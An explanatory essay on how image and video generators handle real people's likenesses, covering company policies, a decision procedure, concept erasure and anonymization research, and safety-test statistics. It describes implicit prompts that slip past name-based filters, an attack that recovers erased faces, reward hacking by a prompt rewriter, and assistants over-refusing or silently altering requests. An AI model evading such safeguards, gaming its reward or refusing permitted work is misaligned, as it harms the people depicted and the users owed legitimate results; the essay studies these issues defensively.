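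Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave a fuller explanation that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She argued that broad restrictions feel safe because nobody sees the good pictures they prevent. For public figures, OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it created an opt-out list that lets "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves.

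Jang is right that a company is badly placed to rank people by importance. But an opt-out list puts the work on the people depicted, who mostly can't tell whether a model has learned their face. Jang also doesn't explain how the list would apply to prompts that describe someone without naming them. A list of names is enough only if the system identifies the person described; otherwise, OpenAI would need a photograph of everyone who opts out.

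For video, OpenAI chose nearly the opposite default. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (30 September 2025) rules out making videos of public figures from text and says the company will block videos of real people unless they have consented. People could consent through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters, which let them choose who could use their face and voice. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says OpenAI's rules were tighter for video than for pictures because of Sora's realism and the addition of motion and sound.

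The rule didn't work well. The actor Bryan Cranston alerted the union SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses (NPR, 2025), and on 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with them. The statement promised that "all artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right "to determine how and whether they can be simulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* describes this as part of a switch from opt-out to opt-in. OpenAI's own card contradicts that for living people, because a consent rule had covered them since launch day. OpenAI failed to enforce that rule. As Tom's Guide notes, OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed, so we can't tell whether implicit prompts were part of the problem.

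OpenAI did change its rule for dead people. When it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, it acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures. But it concluded that famous people and their relatives "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). In practice this was still an opt-out, because the estate had to ask.

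By March 2026 OpenAI also let Sora users upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. The company didn't ask the people shown, so this protected them less than the characters feature did. OpenAI kept blocking public figures who hadn't set up a character.

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the developer interface (API). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to the large amount of computing power Sora used during a shortage, so likeness disputes don't seem to have been the reason for the closure.

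OpenAI's current general rule, in its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibits using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This seems to allow an obvious cartoon but forbid a fake news photograph. The policy doesn't mention descriptions or lookalikes, but it doesn't limit "likeness" to pictures made from a name, so it should cover a recognisable face however the user got it. OpenAI must now approve law enforcement uses, presumably including suspect pictures like those in Goodyear.

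### What other companies allow

Google has been more restrictive for longer. When it let Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024, it excluded "photorealistic identifiable individuals", NBC Los Angeles reported. That phrase could cover a private person, whereas Google Cloud's developer documentation refers only to "a prominent person" and exempts approved projects. Neither wording mentions descriptions or lookalikes, but Google also checks the face in the generated output, so it can catch both.

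The evidence on ByteDance, Adobe and xAI comes from a reseller, a user forum and a news site, so it is a weaker guide to official policy. Scenario's page on ByteDance's Seedance covers faces in uploaded reference pictures, not faces generated from text. Scenario advises users to replace a real photograph with an AI-generated portrait, which is an odd safeguard because a generated portrait can also be a likeness of a real person.

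A reply in *Doesn't meet guidelines*, a thread on Adobe's forum, lists political figures and celebrities among the common reasons Adobe's image generator, Firefly, rejects a request. In March 2025 The Decoder reported that xAI restricted image generation less than OpenAI did, though this may well be out of date. None of these accounts covers Midjourney or mentions descriptions or lookalikes. The leaked DALL·E 3 text from 2023 is still the most explicit about prompts that refer to a real person indirectly.

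Meta's experience suggests that the public dislikes having to opt out, and that people don't see making their photos public as agreeing to appear in images others generate. In July 2026 Meta launched a feature that let users generate images using public Instagram accounts, and withdrew it within days. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reports criticism over privacy, including from a Hollywood union.

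### A decision procedure

A company could combine the considerations so far in a procedure like this:

1. **Rule out the worst scenes.** If the conversation points to a real person and the scene is sexual, decline, even if the likeness would be poor. Decline sexual pictures of children whoever they show.
2. **Look for evidence of intent.** If the prompt and corrections make it fairly clear whom the user means, treat the request as if it contained the name. If it's unclear and the answer matters, ask.
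3. **Check recognisability.** Generate the picture and estimate whether people who know the person would recognise them. If not, show it.
4. **Replace accidental likenesses.** If the face is recognisable but the user apparently meant nobody, regenerate it.
5. **Weigh status and harm.** If the user does want that person, use this table:

| | Harmless scene | Damaging or deceptive scene |
|---|---|---|
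| Public figure | Show it, with a label if it's realistic | Offer a clearly drawn version if that removes the harm, otherwise decline |
| Private person | Show it if the user has a plausible reason or says the person agreed | Decline |

The following five requests show how it works.

A teacher might ask for a picture of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, at work in her laboratory. This description identifies Marie Curie as clearly as her name would. She is a public figure who died in 1934, and the scene is harmless, so the system should generate the image. A label saying the image is AI-generated would be useful because pupils might take it for a historical photograph. DALL·E 3's reported ban on public figures made no exception for the dead, so a system that followed it would have refused this request. That seems too strict, although a company might reasonably let the estate of someone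 who died recently object.

A game designer asks for a poster of a famous pop star, and the output check matches the generated face to a real singer. Nothing else in the conversation points to that singer. The system should regenerate the face, and the designer will probably be glad, since using a real singer's face could cause legal trouble. A company that lets users depict singers by name could argue that it only needs to do this if the singer has opted out. But generating a new face takes so little effort here that it's better to do it anyway.

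A blogger describes a serving head of government by office and country and asks for a realistic photograph of them accepting an envelope of cash. The description clearly identifies a public figure, and the picture would look like evidence of a crime. According to the table, the system should decline the photograph and offer a cartoon. Reasonable policies differ most on this kind of request. A company that puts political speech first might allow the photograph with a visible watermark, while a cautious one might refuse even the cartoon, especially just before an election. The cartoon seems the best compromise because it keeps the joke and wouldn't pass for a news photograph if it were shared without its caption.

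**A bakery owner asks for a film star's double holding a loaf, and identifies the star through their films.** The system should decline the likeness and offer an invented person with the same glamour, because customers could recognise the star and assume an endorsement. That could happen even if the prompt calls the person a double or the picture is a drawing. If the bakery has the star's permission, the company running the system needs some way to verify it, such as Google's list of approved projects. A company that can't check permissions will have to refuse some legitimate advertisers. A parody advertisement is harder to judge, and courts have ruled differently on lookalikes in advertising.

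A user corrects a woman's face over fifteen turns, says it now looks just like the colleague at the next desk, and asks for a picture of her slumped over that desk with a bottle. No gallery of known faces contains the colleague, so the user's remark is the best evidence that the picture is recognisable. She is a private person and the scene could damage her at work, so the system should decline. It shouldn't offer a cartoon instead, because that could humiliate her just as much.

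It's less clear what the system should have done if the user had revealed who she was but wanted only an ordinary portrait. Under a rule like OpenAI's for photographs in Sora, it would probably ask whether she had agreed. Another company's system might draw the portrait without asking, as an artist would for a leaving card.

If the user never mentions the colleague, the conversation looks like one with a novelist describing a character, and the system will probably draw the bottle. A company could prevent this by refusing embarrassing scenes for any face that a user has corrected many times. But that rule would also block many novelists whose characters drink, and users could get around it by asking for the bottle before they correct the face.

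## Training models to avoid or decline a likeness

The procedure above works only if the system can tell when a description identifies someone and can produce a different face when needed. Developers can build these abilities through the training data, the image model, the way each picture is sampled, and the language models that read requests and check results. Most published methods start from a name, and few researchers have tested them on prompts without one.

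### Changing the training data

OpenAI says it filtered the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5 to "reduce personal information", but it doesn't say whether that includes faces. A filter that removed only addresses and phone numbers would leave every face in the data.

Deleting whole pictures is more thorough but has side effects. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters against sexual and violent pictures, partly because they removed so many pictures of women that the model became biased against drawing them. A filter that removed every recognisable face could similarly leave a model bad at drawing people.

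Removing duplicates can stop most copying but, as noted earlier, the model can still learn a film star's face from thousands of different photographs.

Developers can also replace names in captions with words like "a man". This weakens the link between the name and the face, but the face stays in the picture. During training, the model still has to remove noise from that face, and it does better if it can predict the face from the remaining words.

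Removing names from training captions could make a person's face easier to generate from a description. Suppose 300 training pictures show a lighthouse keeper playing the accordion, and 200 of them show the same man. If his name is in those 200 captions, the model can learn to draw him when it sees the name and somebody else when it doesn't. If the name is removed, all 300 captions read alike, and a model that fits its data well will draw him about two times in three when asked for a lighthouse keeper playing the accordion. This is a prediction from how training works, not an experimental result, but it's a good reason to test a model with descriptions after removing names from its captions.

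A more direct approach would be to limit how many pictures of each person the model trains on. Verma and colleagues estimated that older models needed a few hundred captioned pictures to learn a face by name. A developer could group the training faces by similarity and keep, say, 50 pictures from each group, without knowing anyone's name. But this requires computing a face embedding for everyone in the data, which raises the same biometric privacy problems as a gallery. Newer models may also be able to learn a face from fewer than 50 pictures.

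### Blocking a feature while the model learns

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz, whose α − δ bound turned out to be nearly always empty, also propose a training method. It lets a model learn from a picture while blocking one feature of it. Each picture gets two captions, one for what the model should learn ("a panda doing kung fu") and one for what it shouldn't (the shorts, ears and markings of the film character Po). For each caption, the software computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights so that it predicts the picture better. It then subtracts the part of the wanted gradient g that points along the forbidden gradient f:

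g′ = g − λ (g·f / ‖f‖²) f

If g = (3, 4) and f = (1, 0), then λ = 1 gives g′ = (0, 4), so the update has no component in the forbidden direction. The software then rescales g′ to the length of g.

The paper proves that with λ = 1, a small update doesn't improve the model's prediction of the forbidden feature. The experiments used λ = 0.1 because training became unstable at λ = 1, so the proof doesn't cover the trained models. In the example, λ = 0.1 gives (2.7, 4), which leaves nine tenths of the forbidden component in place.

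The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. In the largest test, with 2,413 video frames, a copy detector's similarity score fell from 0.62 to 0.22. The test prompts left out the protected features, so they were similar to implicit prompts. But the detector is designed to find copied pictures, and the paper mentions a recognisable actor only as a theoretical example. Protecting a real person would require a forbidden caption that describes what makes the face recognisable, which is hard to do in words. The method also can't remove a face that the model learned before this stage of training.

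### Erasing a person from a finished model

Concept erasure retrains a finished model so that a name no longer produces its target. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, build on a well-known version called Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, ε₀, and trains a second copy, ε. Both receive a noisy picture x and predict the noise in it. With c for the celebrity's name, the training target and the loss are

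target = ε₀(x) − η [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]

loss = ‖ε(x, c) − target‖²

The bracketed term is how much the name changes the frozen original model's prediction, and η sets how strongly to reverse that change. If that model predicts 0.5 for some pixel without a prompt and 0.8 with the name, the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the new model learns to move away from the celebrity whenever the prompt contains the name.

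Only the name c appears in this loss, so the loss doesn't require the model to change its response to the celebrity's job, best-known film or nickname. Training may still change the response to those words if the model processes them much like the name, but they can also keep their own connection to the face.

CRCE adds such phrases to the loss. A language model lists 15 expressions that refer to the same person, such as offices and roles, and 15 similar people whom the image model should still be able to draw. It also rates how certain each connection is, which becomes a weight w between 0.2 and 1. The new loss is

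loss = ESD loss + average of w ‖ε(x, c′) − target‖² + average of w ‖ε(x, r) − ε₀(x, r)‖²

The second term gives each alternative phrase c′ the same target as the name. The third keeps the predictions for each similar person r close to the original ones.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 15 celebrities with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained on ten phrases per person and kept five for testing. A vision-language model then judged whether each image showed the celebrity:

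| Method | Shown when the prompt has the name | Shown from unseen phrases | Similar people still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90.9% | 17.9% | 93.2% |
| ESD | 1.8% | 10.8% | 68.4% |
| UCE | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| CRCE | 1.8% | 1.3% | 87.0% |

ESD removed 98% of the likenesses that the name had produced, but only 40% of those from the other phrases. This is the clearest evidence that a model can still produce a person's face from an implicit prompt after the name has been erased. CRCE closed most of the gap, even for phrases that weren't used in its training.

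UCE and MACE, which redirect a name to something unrelated, also did well on unseen phrases, but in this test they damaged the model's ability to draw other people. The table may be unfair to these two methods. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found that models altered with them still drew 81% and 90% of similar celebrities, while its figure for ESD, 69%, was almost identical to the table's. The two studies used different people and judges, but those differences hardly explain a gap between 5% and 81%.

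CRCE has only 75 test phrases for celebrities, mostly phrases such as titles and roles, so the result is weak evidence about physical descriptions. If training erases a phrase that names an office and someone else later takes that office, the model would keep steering the phrase away from the former holder and might spoil pictures of the new one.

EMMA comes closer to testing longer descriptions. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each of 50 celebrities, and the researchers made 30 images from each. A classifier trained on 2,300 celebrities checked whether each image showed the right person. Before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the celebrity in 90% of images when prompted with the name, but in only 4.0% with a short description and 7.5% with a long one. After erasure with ESD, the rates for descriptions were 0.8% and 2.1%. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, the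 low rates mostly reflect the original model's failure to draw the right person from a description, so the test can't show much about erasure.

The same study's results for everyday objects suggest that if a model understood descriptions better, long descriptions might still produce a person's likeness after erasure. The original model drew the described object in 77% of images with long descriptions. After erasure with MACE, the object appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt named it, but in 29.5% when the prompt described it at length.

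Two of the five methods made likenesses from descriptions more common. Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a name like a general term such as "a person", raised the rate of likenesses from short descriptions from 4.0% to 9.3%. It isn't clear why. The retrained model may draw clearer faces in general, since the classifier also recognised more of the celebrities whom the training did not target.

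Erasing one person from a model can damage its pictures of other people because it uses much of the same knowledge to draw every face. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) calls this shared knowledge a "face prior" and tries to separate it from what is specific to the target. With an earlier method, erasing Bruce Lee noticeably changed the model's pictures of Tom Cruise. The new method more than halved that change, according to a standard measure of how much two sets of pictures differ.

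Erasure can also fail despite a low recognition rate. *TEA* (2026) notes that a picture without a face counts as "not recognised", so a method can score well by preventing the model from drawing faces. With another method, GLoCE, the model still drew faces but rarely produced the ten erased celebrities from ordinary prompts. However, an attack that used full access to the model to search for better prompts recovered them in 38% of 50 attempts. Ordinary users of a commercial product don't have that access, but the result suggests that erasure often stops ordinary prompts from producing a face without removing the model's ability to draw it.

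Newer work still generally tests with names. *GEM* (2026) erases people from the more recent FLUX model, then checks whether the face is gone by inserting the celebrity's name into simple prompt templates.

In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) train Stable Diffusion not to produce nudity while preserving its ability to produce recognisable portraits of 110 celebrities. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and report that their model keeps this ability at 90.7%. They also list the disappearance of the celebrity as a weakness of MACE. They measure recognisability with the same classifier as Wei and colleagues, who count a recognised celebrity as a failure. Anyone choosing an erasure method by its published scores should check whether the paper counts recognisable faces as successes or failures.

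### A prefix that changes the face

Erasing people one at a time can't protect everyone. In *Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation*, Shi, Zhang and Shan (2024) tried to develop a general way to anonymize people. They left the image model unchanged and trained ten vectors that are added to the start of every prompt and act like invented words.

For each of 100 public figures, they paired a prompt c₁ containing the name with a description c₂ of the person's sex, origin, job and features. Albert Einstein became a German-born male physicist with a bushy moustache and unkempt hair. The training target was

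ε(x, c₂) + α [ε(x, c₂) − ε(x, c₁)]

With α = 1, this takes the prediction for the description and moves it twice as far from the prediction for the named person. The result should be someone of the same general type with a different face.

For 100 people not used in training, the prefix reduced the average ArcFace similarity to the real person from 0.30 to 0.04 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adapted to SDXL, it reduced similarity from 0.27 to 0.08. This is a good result for names, and better than erasing a list of people because it covers people who weren't on the list.

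All these tests used the name, though, and the prefix may well do nothing for an implicit prompt. Shi and colleagues trained it to leave the output unchanged when a prompt doesn't specify an identity, so that pictures of apples and anonymous people wouldn't get worse. Its descriptions are also implicit prompts, like those DALL·E 3 produced when it replaced names. The researchers found that these "almost never" led to the person, but they used an old model and mostly physical details. A description that did produce the person's face would be a poor starting point for hiding it.

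The prefix was also much less effective for faces added to the model by fine-tuning it on photographs. It reduced the similarity from 0.53 to 0.43, still higher than the 0.30 for celebrities drawn by name without any protection. Because the prefix isn't part of the model, anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

### Steering a picture while it forms

A system can also intervene during sampling, which avoids retraining the image model. DALL·E 3 did this when it reran prompts that had produced racy pictures. In the standard version of this technique, called classifier guidance, the sampler changes the predicted noise at each step:

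ε′ = ε(x, prompt) − w σ ∇ log(1 − m(x))

Here m(x) is the classifier's estimate of how likely the unfinished picture x is to be racy, σ is the current noise level and w sets the strength. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in x that increases the expression after it fastest. At every step the picture moves slightly towards versions the classifier rates as less likely to be racy, while the prompt still shapes the rest. OpenAI reports that racy results fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to test for unintended ones.

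If m is a face-match score, the system has to identify the person to steer away from, either by getting a match from a gallery or by inferring a name from the prompt. Because the intermediate images are noisy, it could apply the recognition network to the model's estimate of the finished picture, which a diffusion model can compute at any step. Steering would have to start once that estimate contains a face but before its features have settled.

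Sampling could also fool the recognition network. The gradient leads to whatever change lowers the score fastest, which might be a faint pattern that confuses the network while people still see the same face. A different network should therefore be used to check the result. It should compare the face with the whole gallery again, because making a face less like one person can make it more like another.

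*SHIFT* (2026) steers the model's internal values instead of using an outside classifier. It has been tried on implicit prompts, but only for a cartoon character. The researchers used Snoopy's name to find the direction associated with him, then applied it unchanged to phrases like "Charlie Brown's dog". A score of how well the picture matches the word "Snoopy" fell from 24.6 to 17.0 for that phrase, and from 28.0 to 14.4 when the prompt included his name. This is encouraging, but Snoopy looks the same in every picture, and the direction for one human face may be much harder to separate from the direction for faces in general.

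Other recent sampling methods aim to reduce copying of training pictures. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared how cross-attention heads, the parts of the model that connect words to regions of the picture, behaved with and without the prompt. When the model was copying a training picture, a few heads in the early layers reacted unusually strongly to the prompt. The method picks the three heads with the strongest reaction in each of the first four layers and removes the part of their output that comes from the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the copy-detection score from 0.51 to 0.16, but the pictures matched their prompts somewhat less well.

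In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the picture changes at each step of generation. They record the normal range from about 50 ordinary generations and correct any step that falls outside it. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this removed all copying and added about a hundredth of a second per image.

Neither paper measured whether a face belonged to a particular person, and Lian and colleagues used the captions of the copied pictures, not descriptions of people. Both methods depend on the model behaving abnormally when it copies a single training picture, so they might help the people in duplicated shop photographs. A face learned from hundreds of different photographs may not trigger that behaviour, because the model can draw it in a new scene as it normally does with anything it has learned.

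### Training the language models around the image model

A language model can use facts about the world to work out who a description fits, so it suits implicit prompts better than any of the methods above. Developers can train one as a monitor, a rewriter, or the assistant that answers the user.

OpenAI describes the monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.0 as a multimodal model "trained to reason about content policies". The card for Images 2.5 adds that the monitor reasons about the intent of the prompt. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's training examples for either version, but its account of the older DALL·E 3 classifier for racy pictures shows how such training can go wrong.

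The team first labelled each training picture by whether its prompt looked unsafe, but many labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can still lead to a harmless picture. They corrected the labels with another company's image classifier, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold. They also pasted racy pictures into small areas of harmless ones, so that their own classifier would learn to notice details, and pasted harmless pictures into the same areas, so that it couldn't just learn to spot pasting. These changes, together with better settings and a check of several crops per picture, raised recall on 64 difficult pictures from 1.6% to 78.1%.

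Labelling pictures by their prompts would be even worse for likenesses. If a physical description produces the person only 8% of the time, a developer who labelled every resulting picture as a likeness would mislabel 92% of them. People who know the face should label the pictures instead. A developer could also use the pasting method, putting a protected person's face into a crowd scene and a stranger's face in the same place in a second copy.

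Developers could train a prompt rewriter by reinforcement learning. For celebrities, the reward could come from the kind of face comparison that Yang and colleagues used in ImplicitBench. The rewriter would reword a prompt, the image model would draw it, and the reward would be higher if the face no longer matched the celebrity's.

A reward based only on the face would be easy to exploit, because a picture of an empty beach never matches anyone. It also needs a part for keeping to the request, for example

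reward = fit to the request − 10 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Suppose one rewording has a fit of 0.8 and a similarity to the celebrity of 0.5. Its reward is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A vaguer one with a fit of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.7, and the empty beach gets perhaps 0.1. Han and Li met this problem when they removed nudity. Rewarding only safety made pictures match their prompts less well, so they added a reward for matching a cleaned-up caption.

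Even with both parts of the reward, the rewriter might learn to make people face away from the camera, since this lowers the similarity and may barely reduce the fit, so developers would have to look at the pictures as well as the scores. Training the rewriter this way would still improve on the fixed instructions that DALL·E 3 reportedly used, because a rewording that still produced the face would lose reward.

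The assistant can also learn to turn a violating request into a safe one, as the thinking mode of Images 2.0 does. OpenAI calls this Safe Completions. The cartoon for the blogger and the invented star for the bakery owner would both be safe completions. The user gets something useful, and the system doesn't have to rely on catching a bad picture afterwards.

This kind of training can make an assistant avoid real people even when the request is permitted. It might give the teacher an anonymous scientist instead of Marie Curie, which is an over-refusal even though the assistant produces a picture. It can also repeat DALL·E 3's mistake of changing the person without telling the user. The training should therefore reward the assistant for following permitted requests as written, and for telling the user when it has changed something.

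### What the training examples should contain

A model trained mainly on forbidden requests will probably learn shortcuts. It may start to refuse any prompt with a lot of biography in it, or any prompt about a politician. Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they identify someone make such shortcuts useless. The following examples use people who died long ago:

| Prompt | Whom it identifies | Desired response |
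|---|---|---|
| The first woman to win a Nobel Prize, at her laboratory bench | Marie Curie | Show her, with a label if the picture is realistic |
| A woman who has won a science prize, at her laboratory bench | Nobody | Invent a face, and replace it if it turns out to be Curie's |
| A photograph of the sixteenth US president taking a bribe | Abraham Lincoln | Offer a drawing and explain the change |
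| A photograph of an invented country's president taking a bribe | Nobody | Invent a face, and replace it if it turns out to be Lincoln's |

Both kinds of scene appear with and without a real person, so the model can't choose its answer from the laboratory or the bribe alone. In most pairs, the two prompts should also be about equally long and specific, or the model could learn to judge by length. Other pairs should combine a very detailed description of an invented character with a short description that fits only one real person.

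Each training example should include the conversation, any reworded prompt, the finished picture and a judgement of the likeness by people who know the face. Some examples should have a prompt that clearly identifies someone but a picture that fails to show them, and others should have a famous face that appears when nobody was meant. With these examples, the monitor has to learn to look at the picture, while the assistant learns to respond to both the prompt and the picture. When the assistant should refuse, the target response should avoid naming the person unless the prompt already makes it obvious who they are.

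Training on pairs also overrepresents prompts that identify a real person. Suppose half of the training prompts identify someone, but only one in 20 prompts about people does in actual use. If a clue is four times as common in identifying prompts as in other prompts, 80% of the training prompts that contain it will identify a real person, but only 17% of those in actual use will. The model will then mistake too many novelists' characters for real people. Developers can correct for this by adding many ordinary requests to the training set or by adjusting the decision threshold after training.

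Private people need different training examples, because no public fact identifies them. Usually a remark such as "now it looks just like my colleague" reveals that the picture is meant to show a real person, perhaps after a dozen harmless corrections. Developers could write these conversations about invented people, or pay volunteers for the use of their faces so that the pictures are realistic too. Each conversation should be paired with one in which the user makes the same corrections but then says that the face finally matches the heroine of their novel.

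A prompt about the head of a government may refer to a different person after an election than it did when the developers collected the training examples. The examples should therefore include the current date and, for a system that can search, the search results. The correct answer should follow from these, even when the image model still associates the office with the previous holder's face.

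## Measuring whether the safeguards work

The published test closest to this problem is one of the oldest, which OpenAI ran before releasing DALL·E 3 in October 2023. OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures and ran them through the whole system, including its safeguards. A classifier picked out the images with faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from an early version of the system and in none from the launch version.

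A rate of 2.5% seems low for prompts that ask for famous people. ChatGPT had probably removed most of the names, as it did with Kim Jong-un and LeBron James, so the image model would usually have received a description. If so, 2.5% is roughly how often a description still led to a famous face.

OpenAI also ran 500 prompts from an early trial with real users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures. Public figures had appeared in about 3,500 of the trial's images, a little under 2.6%. The 500 prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4's prompts did, which makes them more like implicit prompts. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image system blocked another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

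### What zero failures in 500 means

If a system fails on a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on about 0.6% of prompts, or one in 170, therefore has a 5% chance of a perfect score on a 500-prompt test. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

The improvement over the early version is real, though. If the failure rate were still 2.5%, the chance of no failures in 500 would be about three in a million.

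The 0.6% limit applies to prompts, not images, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of GPT-4's prompts the system refused. If it refused the same share as in the test with users' prompts, 186 prompts led to an image, and the limit for images is 1.6%.

The same distinction applies to the 0.7% figure, which is the share of all 500 risky user prompts that ended in an image of a public figure. Only 186 of those prompts got past every refusal. Since 0.7% of 500 is 3.5, the failure rate among images that passed every check and were shown is 3.5/186, or about 1.9%. (The count may be fractional because OpenAI averaged several runs or made more than one image for some prompts.) With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

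Both results may be too favourable. The labelling could find only people whom GPT-4 or the reviewers recognised. OpenAI had also extended its blocklist and added other safeguards after studying the same user trial, so the safeguards might do worse on new prompts. The system refused 62.8% of the user prompts, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those would have produced a harmless image.

### The price of catching more

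A useful test measures both recall and over-refusal, because a system that refused everything would have perfect recall. Suppose users send 100 requests that violate the policy and 900 that it allows. A safeguard that stops 90 of the violating requests and 45 of the allowed ones has a recall of 90% and an over-refusal rate of 5%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports two scores, shown in the table below. "Safety" measures how well the system avoids producing anything that violates the policy, and "correct acceptance" measures how well it avoids refusing what the policy allows. OpenAI measured both with only the prompt and output checks, then again with the chat model also able to refuse.

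| Source of prompts | Chat model can refuse | Safety | Correct acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | no | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Outside testers | yes | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Written automatically | no | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Written automatically | yes | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | no | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world scenarios | yes | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the automatically written prompts, chat refusals prevented about 6 more violations per 1,000 violating requests and caused 69 more wrong refusals per 1,000 permitted ones. (This assumes that each score is a share of the relevant kind of request, which the addendum doesn't spell out.)

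In the real-world scenarios, chat refusals led to 3 fewer violations per 1,000 violating requests and 3 more wrong refusals per 1,000 permitted ones. This trade looks much better, but most real requests are harmless, so wrong refusals would far outnumber the violations prevented. If 1% of a million requests violate the policy, chat refusals would stop 30 more bad images among the 10,000 violating requests and wrongly refuse 2,970 more of the 990,000 permitted ones, or 99 wrong refusals for each bad image stopped. That could be worth it for a sexual image of a real person, but hardly for an ordinary portrait that happens to look like an actor.

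Oddly, the system was less safe with real-world scenarios than with prompts from people trying to break it. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Perhaps deliberate attacks contain more words that give them away. If so, implicit prompts would be harder to catch, since they often look ordinary.

The addendum describes OpenAI's policy on public figures but gives no score for it. It reports separate results only for erotic content, violent or hateful images, and instructions for illicit activities. One safety score in the last group, 0.999, comes from 25 examples. Even a perfect result on 25 examples is compatible with a failure rate of 11%.

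Over-refusal also differs greatly between products that use the same image model. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on harmless prompts that sound risky. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of the prompts related to individual privacy through the developer interface and 88.0% through ChatGPT. The chat model presumably caused most of the difference. The researchers added an instruction not to reword the prompt, which may have made ChatGPT more likely to refuse. They also kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

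Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal across models and categories, so the systems that blocked more harmful prompts generally blocked more harmless ones too. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out prompts that look safe but are designed to produce a harmful image. This makes sense for measuring over-refusal, but it excludes most implicit prompts written by users who are hiding their target.

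### Sora 2 and the missing row

To test the safeguards for its video model Sora 2, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and generated videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. For nudity and sexual content using someone's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.40% of the bad videos and allowed 97.60% of the harmless ones. For the same kind of content without a likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 96.20%.

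These results are good, but they mostly measure whether the system detects sexual content. A nudity filter can block a sexual video of an actor without recognising the actor. The table has no row for likeness alone, even though the same card includes a commitment to block videos of real people who haven't consented. The unauthorised videos that Bryan Cranston complained about a few weeks later would have counted in a row only if they also contained something like violence or nudity.

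### Why thinking mode has lower recall

OpenAI published more detail for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images violated its policies. It then measured how many of the violating images each check would have caught by itself:

| Mode | Violating images | Prompt check | Output check | Both together | Missed, as a share of all attempts |
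|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 685 of 3,112 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 0.84% |

The missed share, which is about the same in both modes, is the product of two numbers:

missed share = share of attempts that produce a violating image × (1 − recall)

This gives 22.0% × 3.9% for the ordinary mode and 6.7% × 12.5% for thinking mode, which both come to a little over 0.8%.

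Recall can fall even when the share of prompts that produce a bad image the checks miss stays the same, as in this invented example. Suppose the ordinary mode would make 200 obviously bad images and 20 subtly bad ones from 1,000 prompts. The checks catch all the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones, so they miss 8 of 220, and recall is 96.4%. Given the same prompts, thinking mode makes safe images for most of those that led to obviously bad ones, leaving 45 obviously bad images and the same 20 subtly bad ones. The checks work as before and miss 8 of 65, so recall falls to 87.7%.

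Recall depends on which bad images reach the check, so a company that improves its image model can make its checks look worse. The final figures, 27 missed images in the ordinary mode and 58 in thinking mode, are too close to show that either mode is safer. OpenAI ran each prompt more than twice on average in thinking mode, so those 6,944 attempts provide less information than 6,944 different prompts would.

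The output check is probably the most relevant column for implicit prompts. If the prompt check missed every implicit prompt, and the output check did as well on faces as it does on violations in general, the ordinary mode would miss 12.7% of violating images instead of 3.9%. The card has no separate result for likenesses, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how realistic this estimate is. The card also has no figure for over-refusal.

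### Images 2.5 and the "Other" category

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, breaks its results down by policy area. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and requests based on images. In this category, OpenAI found that 1.64% of prompts to Sunburst and 1.53% of prompts to Flare, its two new models, led to a violating image that the user would have seen. The figure for Images 2.0 was 2.08%.

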